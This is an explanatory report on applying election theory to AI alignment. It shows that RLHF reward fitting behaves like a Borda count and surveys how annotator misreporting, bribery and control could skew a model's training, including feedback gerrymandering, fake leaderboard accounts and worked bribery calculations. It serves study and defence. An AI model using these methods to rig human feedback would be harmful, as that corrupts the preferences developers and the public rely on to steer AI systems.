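# Bribery and Control in the Aggregation of Human Values for AI

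## How are many people's values combined into one AI system?

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to behave as people want. People want different things, so a developer who consults more than one person needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one outcome. That outcome can be the winner of an election, a ranking, or the way a chatbot answers a question. Anyone who can distort the preferences can also distort the outcome. Researchers who study elections have worked on this problem for decades, asking how hard it is to change a result by lying on a ballot, paying voters, or deciding who may vote or run. Applying their findings to AI first requires knowing where people's preferences enter a model's training and who combines them.

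### From comparisons to a reward

A language model is first trained to predict text, which does not by itself make it helpful or safe. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judgments to change its behaviour. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) divides the usual procedure into three phases. In the first, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers. In the second, the model produces pairs of responses to the same prompt, and an annotator (a person whose judgments steer the training) picks the better one in each pair. The developer uses many of these choices to fit a reward function, usually a second neural network, which gives any response a numerical score. In the third, the language model writes new responses, and training pushes it towards those that the reward function scores highly. A penalty keeps the model from drifting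 too far from its starting point, because the reward function is accurate only on text similar to what the annotators saw.

The aggregation happens in the middle phase. Developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, under which response *x* beats response *y* with probability

$$P(x \text{ beats } y) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(y)}}$$

where *r*(*x*) is the reward of *x*. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Equal rewards make the choice a coin flip, and a lead of 1 gives *x* a 73% chance of winning. The developer then looks for the rewards under which the recorded choices would have been most probable. Note that the formula has a single *r* for everybody. If two annotators disagree about a pair, the fit treats their disagreement as noise around one shared scale of quality.

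To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. A contractor ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons, and the reward data covered some 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward functions fitted to four-fifths of them predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the people in the training data, so the choice of contractors within this group made little difference. That may not hold for a broader public. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values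 in general.

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the same comparisons and Bradley-Terry formula but drops the separate reward function and the reinforcement learning. It adjusts the language model directly, raising the probability of the preferred response and lowering that of the rejected one, so the model's own probabilities act as an implicit reward.

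In a public consultation on written principles, a developer asks people about general rules of conduct instead of single responses, then trains the model to follow the resulting document. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, is a document that describes how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, compared their views with the Model Spec, and changed it in response to some of the disagreements.

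### Six voting rules

Social choice theory is the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. This report uses six of its many voting rules. Here, an option is anything a rule can choose or rank, such as a candidate, a response, or a principle.

- **Plurality:** each voter names one option, and the option with the most votes wins.
- **Borda count:** each voter ranks the options, and an option earns one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot.
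- **Copeland:** every pair of options meets in a majority vote, and an option's score is its wins minus its losses.
- **Approval:** each voter marks all the options they find acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins.
- **Median:** each voter names a point on a scale, and the middle one wins, so that ratings of 3, 6 and 6 give 6.
- **Random dictatorship:** a lottery picks one ballot, and the top option on it wins.

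A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. The Copeland voting rule always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, but the plurality and Borda rules may not.

The choice of rule can matter a great deal. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options:

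| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The same sincere ballots give a different result under each of four voting rules. B wins under plurality, with nine first places. C wins under Borda, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its ballots to those voters' next choices. This removes C, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Copeland produces a three-way tie because majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

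### The voting rule inside RLHF

RLHF uses a rule for combining annotators' preferences, even if nobody on the training team chose one. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a Bradley-Terry model fit to equally sampled pairs ranks the options by their Borda counts. They credit Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) with related results, and added the case where annotators differ in ways that the reward function doesn't take into account, which is the normal case in RLHF.

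The proof is short. Let *p*(*a*,*c*) be the share of comparisons between *a* and *c* that *a* won, and write σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*c*)) for the Bradley-Terry probability that *a* beats *c*. At the best fit, no small change to *r*(*a*) can make the data more probable. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every option *a*,

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

In words, the wins that the model predicts for *a* must add up to the wins that *a* actually had. We can add one half, the chance that *a* would beat an exact copy of itself, to both sides. The left side is then a sum over all the options, including *a*, so it is the same function for every option, evaluated at that option's reward. This function increases with the reward, so one option has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher average win rate.

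Ranking options by average win rate gives the Borda order, because an option earns one Borda point for each option ranked below it on a ballot, and each of those points is a pairwise win. Developers often add a small penalty on large rewards to keep the fit stable. The argument still holds, because the penalty only adds another term that increases with the reward. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) showed further that the observed average win rates determine both the order and the values of the fitted rewards.

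If each of the 23 voters judges every pair, C wins 54% of its comparisons, B 52% and A 43%. The fitted rewards are roughly 0.12 for C, 0.06 for B and −0.17 for A, so training would steer a model towards C. The fit also predicts that B beats A about 56% of the time, although 12 of the 23 voters prefer A, because a single scale of rewards cannot represent majority preferences that form a cycle.

Even when majority preferences don't form a circle, the option that beats every other one in head-to-head votes, called the Condorcet winner, can lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a case in which option *a* beats both *b* and *c* with 60% of the votes, while *b* beats *c* with 90%. Although *a* is the Condorcet winner, its average win rate is 60% and that of *b* is 65%, so *b* gets the higher reward. This happens only because the options include *c*, which hardly anybody wants. In their example,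 *a* also has by far the highest average value to the annotators.

No fitting procedure can recover how much people value each option on average from comparisons alone. Suppose *a* is worth 0 to everyone, while *b* is worth 3 to half of the annotators and −1 to the rest. Then *b* is better on average. If the two values of *b* were 1 and −3 instead, *b* would be worse on average. The annotators' choices would split evenly in both cases, so no algorithm could tell the cases apart, however many comparisons it had. A developer who collects only comparisons therefore has to combine them by a rule that ignores strength of feeling, and which rule to use is an open question.

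The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward function flexible enough to take any shape, so it may describe real training only approximately. Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a synthetic test where they knew the true values, and found that the fitted scores followed the Borda count closely and departed from the average values, as predicted. They also used a public dataset in which annotators had judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. On prompts designed to extract harmful answers, a reward function fitted to the helpfulness half scored the harmful response higher 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one fitted to the harmlessness half and 25.1% for one fitted to all the data. This shows that pooling settles a conflict between two standards without anyone deciding how to settle it. It is weaker evidence for Borda in particular, since other ways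 of pooling would also give a figure between the other two.

The assumption most likely to fail is equal sampling. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) repeats the proof for public leaderboards, where users vote between the answers of competing models, and warns that the equivalence may break down if some pairs are compared more often than others. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, extends the Borda result to direct preference optimisation, where each response is compared with responses drawn from the starting model. It then lists ways in which practice departs from the theory: developers may oversample long or controversial responses, and different groups of annotators may judge different pairs. RLHF therefore follows the Borda rule only under idealised conditions, while a deployed system uses an unevenly weighted version in which the weights depend on who selects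 the pairs.

### Alignment as social choice

Conitzer and colleagues therefore argue that alignment researchers should choose the aggregation rule openly instead of leaving it implicit in the statistics. Developers already decide whom to ask, how to ask them and how to merge the answers, and social choice theorists have studied the consequences of such decisions. Conitzer and colleagues expect a fairer system, fewer mistakes (a varied group is less likely to miss something important) and wider acceptance. Their most concrete proposal changes the middle phase of RLHF. In the basic version, one annotator ranks each set of responses. Under the proposal, the developer would have a jury rank each set, merge the rankings by a deliberately chosen rule, and fit the reward function to the merged ranking. A jury of seven would need to make seven times as many judgments as a single annotator.

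Every rule has faults. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship of one voter can always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences and rank each pair of options only by how voters rank that pair. But some rules are worse than they need to be. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) showed that Bradley-Terry fitting and broad generalisations of it fail basic standards from social choice theory, and designed replacements with stronger guarantees.

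*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes the limits of the analogy with elections. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that every voter ranks all of them. Annotators see only a tiny fraction of an unlimited space of prompts and responses, and the reward function must also score responses that nobody has judged. Dai and Fleisig conclude that some classical standards matter less in this setting, including strategyproofness, the guarantee that no single voter can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues disagree, arguing that annotators can have an incentive to misreport because voters under Borda can. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Dai and Fleisig have in mind individuals acting alone. One annotator among many may have little to gain from misreporting, but that does not rule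 out manipulation by an outsider who pays fifty of them.

People's preferences could also enter at stages other than fine-tuning. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) follow the development of an AI system from start to finish and find collective decisions at almost every stage. These include whether anyone should build the system for a given purpose at all, which data to use, who labels them, what training should optimise, how good the system must be before release, and which sources it may consult once it is running.

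They match many of these decisions to a known voting problem. For setting a numerical threshold for release, a median works well because it limits the influence of extreme answers. Choosing the principles for a model's written constitution, as in the public process Collective Constitutional AI, resembles electing a committee. Their work is conceptual, with no experiments, and they report that developers rarely use explicit voting rules in RLHF, where disagreement among annotators is still resolved only implicitly. Their work also helps identify where tampering could occur, because somebody could rig the result wherever the public could have a say.

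Bachmann and colleagues keep the developer out of the electorate, on the ground that it ultimately decides what the system looks like. In the language of elections the developer is the organiser, and the other roles fall into place around it:

| Election | RLHF | Consultation on principles | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter | Annotator | Member of the public who takes part | Annotators are hired workers and may not represent the people whom the model affects |
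| Candidate | Response to a prompt | Proposed principle | The supply of possible responses is unlimited, and annotators see only a sample |
| Ballot | Choice between two responses, or a ranking of several | Survey answer or vote on a principle | Each annotator judges a small share of the options |
| Voting rule | Bradley-Terry fit, which gives the Borda order if all pairs meet equally often | The developer's method of turning answers into a text | RLHF needs a score for every possible response, where an election needs a winner |
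| Election organiser | Developer, who selects the annotators, prompts, pairs and fitting method | Developer, who selects the participants and questions and edits the text | The developer also owns the system that results |

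## How do lying, bribery and control differ?

Election researchers classify attacks on a vote by who acts and what they change. In misreporting, which the election literature calls manipulation, a voter, such as an annotator, submits a false ballot to get a result they prefer. In bribery, an outsider pays to change other people's ballots. In control, someone with power over the procedure, such as a developer, leaves every ballot sincere but changes who votes, what they vote on, or how voters or options are grouped.

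### Misreporting

Suppose three annotators rank four responses under the Borda count, so a first place is worth three points. Maria's true ranking is *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*. The other two both rank them *c*, *b*, *d*, *a*. If everyone is honest, *c* wins with 7 points to *b*'s 6. If Maria submits *b*, *a*, *d*, *c* instead, *b* wins with 7 points to *c*'s 6. She prefers *b* to *c*, so she benefits from lying.

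Borda is not unusual in this. The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973) and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved what is now the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. It applies to any voting rule that

- takes a ranking from each voter and accepts every possible ranking,
- names exactly one winner, without using chance, and
- allows at least three options to win.

Any such rule that is strategyproof, meaning that no voter can ever gain by misreporting, must be a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite among the possible winners always wins.

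Dropping a condition can make a strategyproof rule possible. With two options, majority vote is strategyproof, because a false ballot can only help the option that the voter likes less. The median is strategyproof if the options lie on a scale and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their own ideal point. A voter whose ideal is above the median can move the result only by naming a point below the median, which moves the result further from their ideal. Random dictatorship, which picks one ballot by lottery, is strategyproof because a ballot matters only if it is picked, and an honest ballot then gets the voter their first choice.

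*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) extends the theorem from voting to RLHF by translating voting problems into RLHF problems. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) identifies a strategyproof limiting case, in which annotators can lie about which response is better but not about how strongly they prefer it.

The theorem guarantees only that a profitable lie exists in some cases. To find one, Maria had to know how the other two would vote and how the points would be added up. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) accordingly treats annotators as strategic once they understand the aggregation rule. A contractor who never sees anyone else's choices may be unable to exploit the rule.

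### Bribery

A briber has less of this problem, because one person can coordinate many ballots. *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2006) began the study of how hard it is to compute a successful bribe. The basic problem is to decide, given the options and everyone's ballots, whether a briber can make a preferred option *p* win by rewriting at most *k* ballots. In the priced version, each voter has a price, and a budget replaces *k*. Voters may also have different weights, like shareholders in a company.

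In both versions, a briber who pays a voter can dictate the whole ballot. But a voter may charge less to swap their second and third choices than to reverse the ballot. In *Swap Bribery*, Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2009) put a price on each swap of two neighbouring options in a voter's ranking. Turning *a*, *b*, *c* into *c*, *b*, *a* takes three swaps, and the bribe costs the sum of their prices. They proved that the cheapest way to turn one ranking into another is to swap once each pair that the two rankings order differently, and no other pair.

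Shift bribery is a special case of bribery in which the briber can only move the preferred option up in voters' rankings. It is a natural model of an advertising campaign that praises one candidate without comparing the others. *Bribery for Coalitions in Parliamentary Elections* (2025) extends it to a set of allied parties, letting the briber move any of them up past parties outside the set. A company that wants a chatbot to recommend its products might have a similar aim, since it would be happy with any of several responses.

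The variant of bribery closest to RLHF is microbribery, where the briber pays for each pairwise comparison that a voter reverses. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2008) studies it for voters whose preferences may be cyclic. In its example, Bob will wait a little longer for a diner than for fast food, and a little longer again for a fancy restaurant than for the diner, but he chooses fast food over the fancy restaurant because the difference in waiting time is too large. An annotator who judges responses in pairs can easily produce such a cycle, because nothing forces the separate choices to be consistent. Swap and shift bribery fit better where annotators submit whole rankings, as the contractors for InstructGPT did.

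The obvious AI counterpart is an outsider who pays annotators to favour certain responses. A developer has less need for secret payments, because it already pays the annotators and writes their instructions. According to CBS News, a Business Insider investigation found that xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, had told its human "AI tutors" to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". If such instructions change the annotators' choices, they have the same formal effect as a bribe.

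### Control

The person who controls an election is usually its organiser, whom the literature calls the chair. In the standard model, which Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick introduced in 1992, the chair knows every voter's preferences and can make one kind of change:

- **Adding or deleting voters:** the chair brings in up to *k* people from a pool of unregistered voters, or excludes up to *k* existing ones.
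- **Adding or deleting options:** the chair brings in options from a pool of possible spoilers, with or without a limit on their number, or removes up to *k* options.
- **Partitioning voters:** the chair splits the voters into two groups. Each group votes on all the options, and the two winners meet in a final in which everyone votes.
- **Partitioning options:** the chair splits the options into two sets, and everyone votes in each round. Either both sets hold a first round and their winners meet in the final, or only one set does and its winner faces the whole of the other set.

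Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick studied constructive control, where the chair wants a particular option to win. *Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) added destructive control, where the chair only wants a particular option to lose and may not simply delete it.

Rothe, in the lecture slides *Preference Aggregation by Voting*, gives an example of what partitioning voters can do. Ten people vote by plurality:

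| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | *a* | *c* | *b* |
| 3 | *b* | *a* | *c* |
| 4 | *c* | *a* | *b* |

In a single vote, option *c* wins with four first places. Suppose the chair instead puts two of *c*'s supporters in a group with the three supporters of *a*, and the other two in a group with the three supporters of *b*. Option *c* loses 3–2 in both groups, and *a* beats *b* 7–3 in the final, although nobody has changed their mind or been dishonest.

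Researchers usually count 44 standard types of control, because they distinguish constructive from destructive aims, different ways of handling ties, and whether a shared victory is enough. Earlier researchers found seven pairs of types that are the same problem under every voting rule, as Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues report in *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026). Chavrimootoo and colleagues proved that a constructive type is never the same as a destructive one.

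In AI, the chair's powers may belong to the developer or to a platform, meaning here a company that supplies annotators or runs a site where people vote. Outsiders can exercise some of them too:

| Change | In an election | In AI training or consultation | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding voters | A party drives its supporters to the polls | Someone opens fake accounts, or recruits annotators from a favourable group | Outsider, platform, developer |
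| Deleting voters | Officials hold the vote at a time or place that keeps some people away | Someone filters out certain annotators' judgments | Platform, developer |
| Partitioning voters | Politicians redraw voting districts | Someone chooses which people judge which items | Platform, developer |
| Adding options | A new candidate takes votes from a rival | Someone submits extra proposals, or generates extra responses for comparison | Outsider, platform, developer |
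| Deleting options | Officials disqualify a candidate | Someone leaves out a response or principle | Platform, developer |
| Partitioning options | A committee chair arranges proposals into separate votes | Someone compares responses in batches and lets only the winners meet | Platform, developer |

Fake accounts do not fit the definition perfectly, because no sincere voter is behind them. But they change the count just as real supporters added by the chair would, and only the site's defences limit their number. The incentive to cheat can be large. Constantin reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) that every major lab uses Arena, which ranks AI models by public vote, and that its paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

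Grouping is harder to spot. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) imagine that Alice is more likely than Bob to call health answers unsafe, while Bob is more likely than Alice to call political answers unsafe. Giving Alice the health answer and Bob the political one makes "unsafe" verdicts more likely than the reverse. Both judge honestly and do the same amount of work either way.

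To test this, they used a dataset in which 104 people had judged the safety of the same chatbot responses. An algorithm predicted each person's verdicts from their past ones and assigned people to responses to get as many "unsafe" verdicts as possible. It did not change anyone's workload, or the number or gender balance of the judges for each response. A model trained on the selected judgments flagged 72% of new responses as unsafe, compared with 16% when the assignment ignored past judgments. On another split of the same data, the figures were 5% and 0%, so the size of the effect varies widely. In a second experiment, on ratings of hazards in road videos, the researchers could push a model's scores up or down by about 3.5 points out of 100. The gap between the raised and lowered scores shrank when a public rule fixed some of the assignments in advance.

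This differs from the textbook partition because it has no final round and each person judges only some of the items. It was simulated with recorded judgments, and nobody has shown that a developer has done it deliberately. Still, a check that counts only how much each group contributed would miss it.

### What each attack costs in a 60–40 vote

Suppose that 100 annotators choose between two policies for a model. Sixty prefer policy A, and 40 prefer policy B. An attacker who wants B to win outright has these options:

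| Attack | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 60 | 40 |
| Bribe 11 supporters of A | 49 | 51 |
| Add 21 supporters of B | 60 | 61 |
| Remove 21 supporters of A | 39 | 40 |

Changing a vote from A to B cuts A's lead by two, while adding or removing a voter cuts it by only one. If A leads by *m* votes, an attacker therefore needs more than *m*/2 bribes, or more than *m* additions or removals, to make B win. An attacker with the destructive aim of denying A an outright win needs only a tie. If A leads by 20 votes, that takes 10 bribes or 20 additions or removals.

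Eleven bribes cost less than 21 fake accounts only if each bribe costs less than about 1.9 times the price of an account. An attacker can also combine bribes and fake accounts, for instance by bribing five annotators, which reduces the lead to 10, and then adding 11 accounts.

In a majority vote between two options, voters gain nothing by misreporting their preference, because a false ballot would help the other side. The vote is therefore strategyproof, but it is still open to both bribery and control.

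Whether grouping helps the attacker depends on how the groups' results are combined. It does not help under the textbook partition, because B cannot win a majority in both halves, so A reaches the final and wins it 60–40. But if the organiser makes five groups of 20 and gives each group one vote, B can win. The organiser places 33 of B's 40 supporters so that B wins three groups 11–9, and puts the other seven in the two groups that A wins. B then wins by three groups to two.

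### Immune, vulnerable and resistant

Election researchers use three terms to describe how well a voting rule withstands a given attack. A rule is immune if the attack can never work. It is vulnerable if the attack sometimes works and a fast algorithm can determine, for any set of ballots, whether it will. It is resistant if the attack sometimes works but determining whether it will is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which no known algorithm is fast on every input.

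Whether a rule is open to control can depend on whether the aim is to make an option win (constructive control) or to stop it from winning (destructive control). A rule that elects the Condorcet winner, and nobody if there is none, is immune to constructive control by adding options, because an option that already fails to beat some rival will still fail to beat it after new options enter. But a new option might beat the current winner, and checking whether one would is easy, so Hemaspaandra and colleagues classify the same rule as vulnerable to destructive control by adding options.

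"Vulnerable" and "resistant" describe how hard an attack is to calculate, not how much it costs. Majority vote is vulnerable to bribery because anyone can work out that the attacker needs to bribe 11 annotators, but the attacker may not be able to afford that many. A single bribe might be enough under a resistant rule if the attacker happens to find the right voter.

Immunity to bribery is not a realistic goal, because any rule whose outcome depends on how people vote can be influenced by paying them to vote differently. Faliszewski and colleagues note in their 2008 paper that some unnatural rules are immune, such as one under which every candidate wins.

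### When the same act is legitimate

None of these definitions refers to motive, consent or secrecy. Faliszewski and colleagues wrote in 2006 that "bribes are simply payments", and that accepting one implies no moral failure. In a later paper, they suggest reading a voter's price as the difficulty of persuading that person to join a coalition. Elkind and colleagues treat legal campaigning as a form of bribery, and do the same for an authority correcting mistakes in ballots while changing them as little as possible. Similarly, a developer who recruits annotators from a country missing from its pool is adding voters, and may well make the result fairer.

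Much of what the formal definitions count as control is routine in RLHF. Annotation is expensive, so *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics of RLHF, recommends choosing the comparisons and annotators that will provide the most information about the reward function. Developers may also want to discard careless work. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators. This reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. They argue that inconsistent answers often reflect no real preference, so removing these annotators may well bring the data closer to what people think, even though it is also a way of changing the result by deleting voters.

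Whether such a filter is proper depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment, in which case the developer should pick people who will judge as the designers would. They may provide evidence, which calls for people who are likely to know the answer. Or they may have authority as representatives of the population, which calls for a random, representative sample. Removing inconsistent annotators makes sense if they are there to provide evidence, but if they are there as representatives, it excludes people who were entitled to a say. Likewise, instructions like xAI's are ordinary management if the tutors stand in for the company, but they would be interference if the tutors were supposed to speak for the public.

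## Which voting rules make rigging hard to compute, and does that stop anyone?

Voters can sometimes gain by lying under almost every voting rule, and bribery can work under any rule whose outcome depends on the votes. In 1989, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proposed another defence, which is to choose a rule under which such attacks exist but take too long to find. They first applied the idea to misreporting and extended it to control in 1992. In 2008, Faliszewski and colleagues illustrated it with a committee chair who could arrange a vote so that a favourite is sure to win, but would need a million years of computing to find the arrangement, so the committee is safe in practice.

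### Which rules resist which attacks

The table below classifies five rules. The first letter in each pair is for an attacker who wants an option to win (constructive), and the second is for one who wants an option to lose (destructive). I means immune, V vulnerable and R resistant. A dash marks a case that the papers used here don't cover. "Condorcet" is the rule that elects the Condorcet winner, or nobody if there is none.

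| Attack | Plurality | Approval | Condorcet | Copeland | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery | V / – | R / – | R / – | R / R | R / – |
| Adding options | R / R | I / V | I / V | R / V | – |
| Deleting options | R / R | V / I | V / I | R / V | – |
| Partitioning options | R / R | V / I or I / I | V / I | R / V | – |
| Adding voters | V / V | R / V | R / V | R / R | – |
| Deleting voters | V / V | R / V | R / V | R / R | R / – |
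| Partitioning voters | V / V or R / R | R / V | R / V | R / R | – |

The control results for plurality, approval and Condorcet come from Hemaspaandra and colleagues, who combined their own findings with those of Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick. The Copeland column is from the 2008 paper, and the bribery results for plurality and approval are from the 2006 paper by Faliszewski and colleagues. *Continuous Computational Social Choice* (Koutecký, Melissinos and colleagues, 2026) lists the Borda results and the Condorcet bribery result. The Borda bribery result is for voters who each have their own price.

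Two cells have two answers because the result depends on how first-round ties are handled. Under plurality, partitioning the voters is easy to compute if tied options all drop out, but NP-hard if they all advance.

No rule is best in every row of the table. Plurality resists changes to the list of options, but it is easy to compute how many voters to bribe, add or remove. Copeland resists every constructive attack in the table. Faliszewski and colleagues describe it as the first natural rule with an easily computed winner to do so, ending a 15-year search. Copeland is weak against destructive control through the options, where plurality does better.

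Small changes to the voting rule or the form of bribery can change whether rigging is easy or hard to compute. Copeland normally gives each side half a point for a tie. If a tie is worth nothing, or a full point to both sides, adding an unlimited number of options to make a favourite win becomes easy to compute. Bribery under plurality stays easy when some votes weigh more than others, but becomes NP-complete (NP-hard, but with solutions that are easy to check) when voters have both weights and prices. Bribery under approval voting is hard when the briber pays for the whole ballot, but easy when the briber pays for each approval changed. Barr, Hartman and colleagues (2026) found in *Coalition Tactics* that, in elections where parties win seats in proportion to their votes, swap bribery is easy to compute if every party can enter parliament, but NP-hard if a party first needs a minimum share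 of the vote.

Two of the proofs have also needed repair, though neither repair changed a result. The 1992 proof that Condorcet resists the deletion of voters relied on voters who ranked some options equally, which its model did not allow. Faliszewski and colleagues found the error and supplied a valid proof. In March 2026, Hemaspaandra and colleagues corrected part of one of their 2005 proofs.

### An easy bribe and a hard one

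Suppose 100 annotators vote by plurality on three policies. Policy A has 40 votes, B has 35 and C has 25. A briber who wants C to win outright should always pay a supporter of whichever rival is ahead to switch to C. The first five bribes bring A down to 35. Two more from A and two from B leave C with 34 votes and its rivals with 33 each. Nine bribes are the minimum, because eight would give C only 33 votes and leave 67 for its rivals, so one of them would have at least 34. A computer could apply the same method to a million voters and a thousand policies almost instantly.

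Nobody knows a comparably fast method for Copeland. Faliszewski and colleagues proved in 2008 that bribery is NP-hard under this rule, using a puzzle called exact cover that was already known to be NP-complete. The puzzle is to decide, given a list of triples drawn from 3*k* items, whether some *k* of the triples contain every item exactly once. They showed how a computer can quickly turn any such puzzle into an election that a briber can win only by solving the puzzle.

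With six items and the triples {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {4,5,6}, the recipe produces 15 voters and nine options: the briber's favourite *p*, two strong rivals *u* and *v*, and one option for each item. The briber can bribe two voters. In head-to-head votes, *p* loses 9–6 to *u* and to *v*, and 8–7 to each of the six items. Option *u* beats every other option, and its leads over all of them except *p* are too large for two bribes to overturn. So *p* can win outright only by beating all eight other options.

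Each bribed voter can narrow a gap by two votes at most. To overturn the 9–6 losses to *u* and *v* with two bribes, the briber must therefore choose two voters who both ranked *u* and *v* above *p*. Seven voters did. Four of them already rank *p* above every item, so bribing them gains nothing against the items. The other three each represent one of the three triples and, of the items, rank only those in their own triple above *p*. The briber has six items to overturn and gets at most three from each voter, so the two triples must not overlap. Bribing the voters for {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} works. If the briber picks {3,4,5} as the second triple, item 6 still beats *p*, and *p* only ties with *u*.

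The puzzle is easy with three triples, but the recipe works for a list of any length. A fast algorithm for planning Copeland bribes would therefore also solve every exact cover puzzle quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

### Why blocking an option is easier under Copeland

An organiser who only wants to stop *p* from winning can try one rival *c* at a time. Under Copeland, the gap between the scores of *p* and *c* is a sum, with one term for their own contest and one for each other option *d*. The term for *d* depends only on how *p* and *c* each do against *d*, so deleting *d* removes that term and leaves the rest unchanged. The organiser can therefore delete the options that add most to *p*'s lead over *c*, up to the limit, and check whether *c* has caught up. If not, the organiser moves on to the next rival. Adding options works the same way.

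This shortcut fails for an organiser who wants *p* to win, because *p* has to finish ahead of every rival, and a deletion that helps *p* against one rival may hurt it against another. Finding a combination of deletions that works against all of them is NP-hard.

### Why a new option cannot rescue a loser under Condorcet

Adding any number of new options cannot make an option beat a rival it already fails to beat. This protection holds no matter how much computing power anyone has.

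The Condorcet rule is also immune to destructive deletion, because a winner that beats every other option on the list also beats every other option on a shorter list. Approval voting has the same two immunities, because adding or deleting an option leaves the approvals of the others unchanged. This assumes that voters do not become stricter when a better option appears.

Condorcet has this immunity, but it elects nobody when majority preferences form a cycle. Copeland, which always names at least one winner, is not immune. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three tie. Somebody then adds D and E, which both lose to A. D beats B and loses to C, while E beats C and loses to B. A now wins alone, with three wins and one loss, although no voter has changed their mind about A, B or C.

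### How often does the worst case arise?

NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, so an NP-hard problem may still be easy on most inputs, including those an attacker faces. Encryption needs a stronger guarantee, because its problems have to be hard for almost every randomly chosen key. The resistance results for voting rules don't provide that guarantee, and researchers have found several ways around them.

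The Copeland proof needs three options for every triple that the briber must pick, plus three more. The problem is easier with few options. With four, voters can submit only 24 rankings, so a bribery plan is a short list of how many voters to move from each ranking to each other one. A theorem by Hendrik Lenstra gives a fast method for solving such whole-number problems when the number of unknowns is fixed.

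In *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting Are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control*, Hemaspaandra, Lavaee and Menton (2012) extended this approach to the Schulze and ranked-pairs rules, which have much more complicated definitions. Organisations such as the Wikimedia Foundation and Debian have used Schulze, and other researchers had recommended ranked pairs because every attack they studied on it was NP-hard. The new algorithms list every pattern of wins that could make the attacker's favourite the winner, then check whether the attack can bring about any of them. The number of patterns depends only on the number of options, so when there are few options, the running time grows only moderately with the number of voters, even for attacks that are NP-hard in general. Hemaspaandra and colleagues report that earlier researchers obtained similar results for control under plurality,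 Borda and Copeland.

A public consultation on a choice of four policies would therefore get little protection from the complexity of its voting rule. With ten options there are 3.6 million possible rankings, so these algorithms may be too slow to use. Rigging can also be hard to compute with few options if some votes count more than others. Under ranked pairs, for instance, planning false ballots for a group of voters with different weights is NP-complete once there are five options. Barr and colleagues found another exception in parliamentary elections, where adding or deleting parties to help a coalition either never works or is hard to compute. The hard cases stay hard even if the organiser changes only a few parties.

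**Imperfect attacks.** An attacker can use any plan that works and is affordable, even if it isn't the cheapest. In the exact cover election above, a briber who could pay three voters instead of two would buy all three triples. In larger elections built the same way, the briber can keep choosing the triple that contains the most items not yet covered. This method never uses more than 11/6 times the smallest possible number of triples, by a standard result on covering problems. So if a perfect plan exists, a briber with about 83% more money than it requires can win without finding it. Researchers have also designed approximation algorithms, which give up some accuracy for speed, to plan false ballots. Such algorithms do not exist for every voting problem, but NP-hardness alone does not rule them out.

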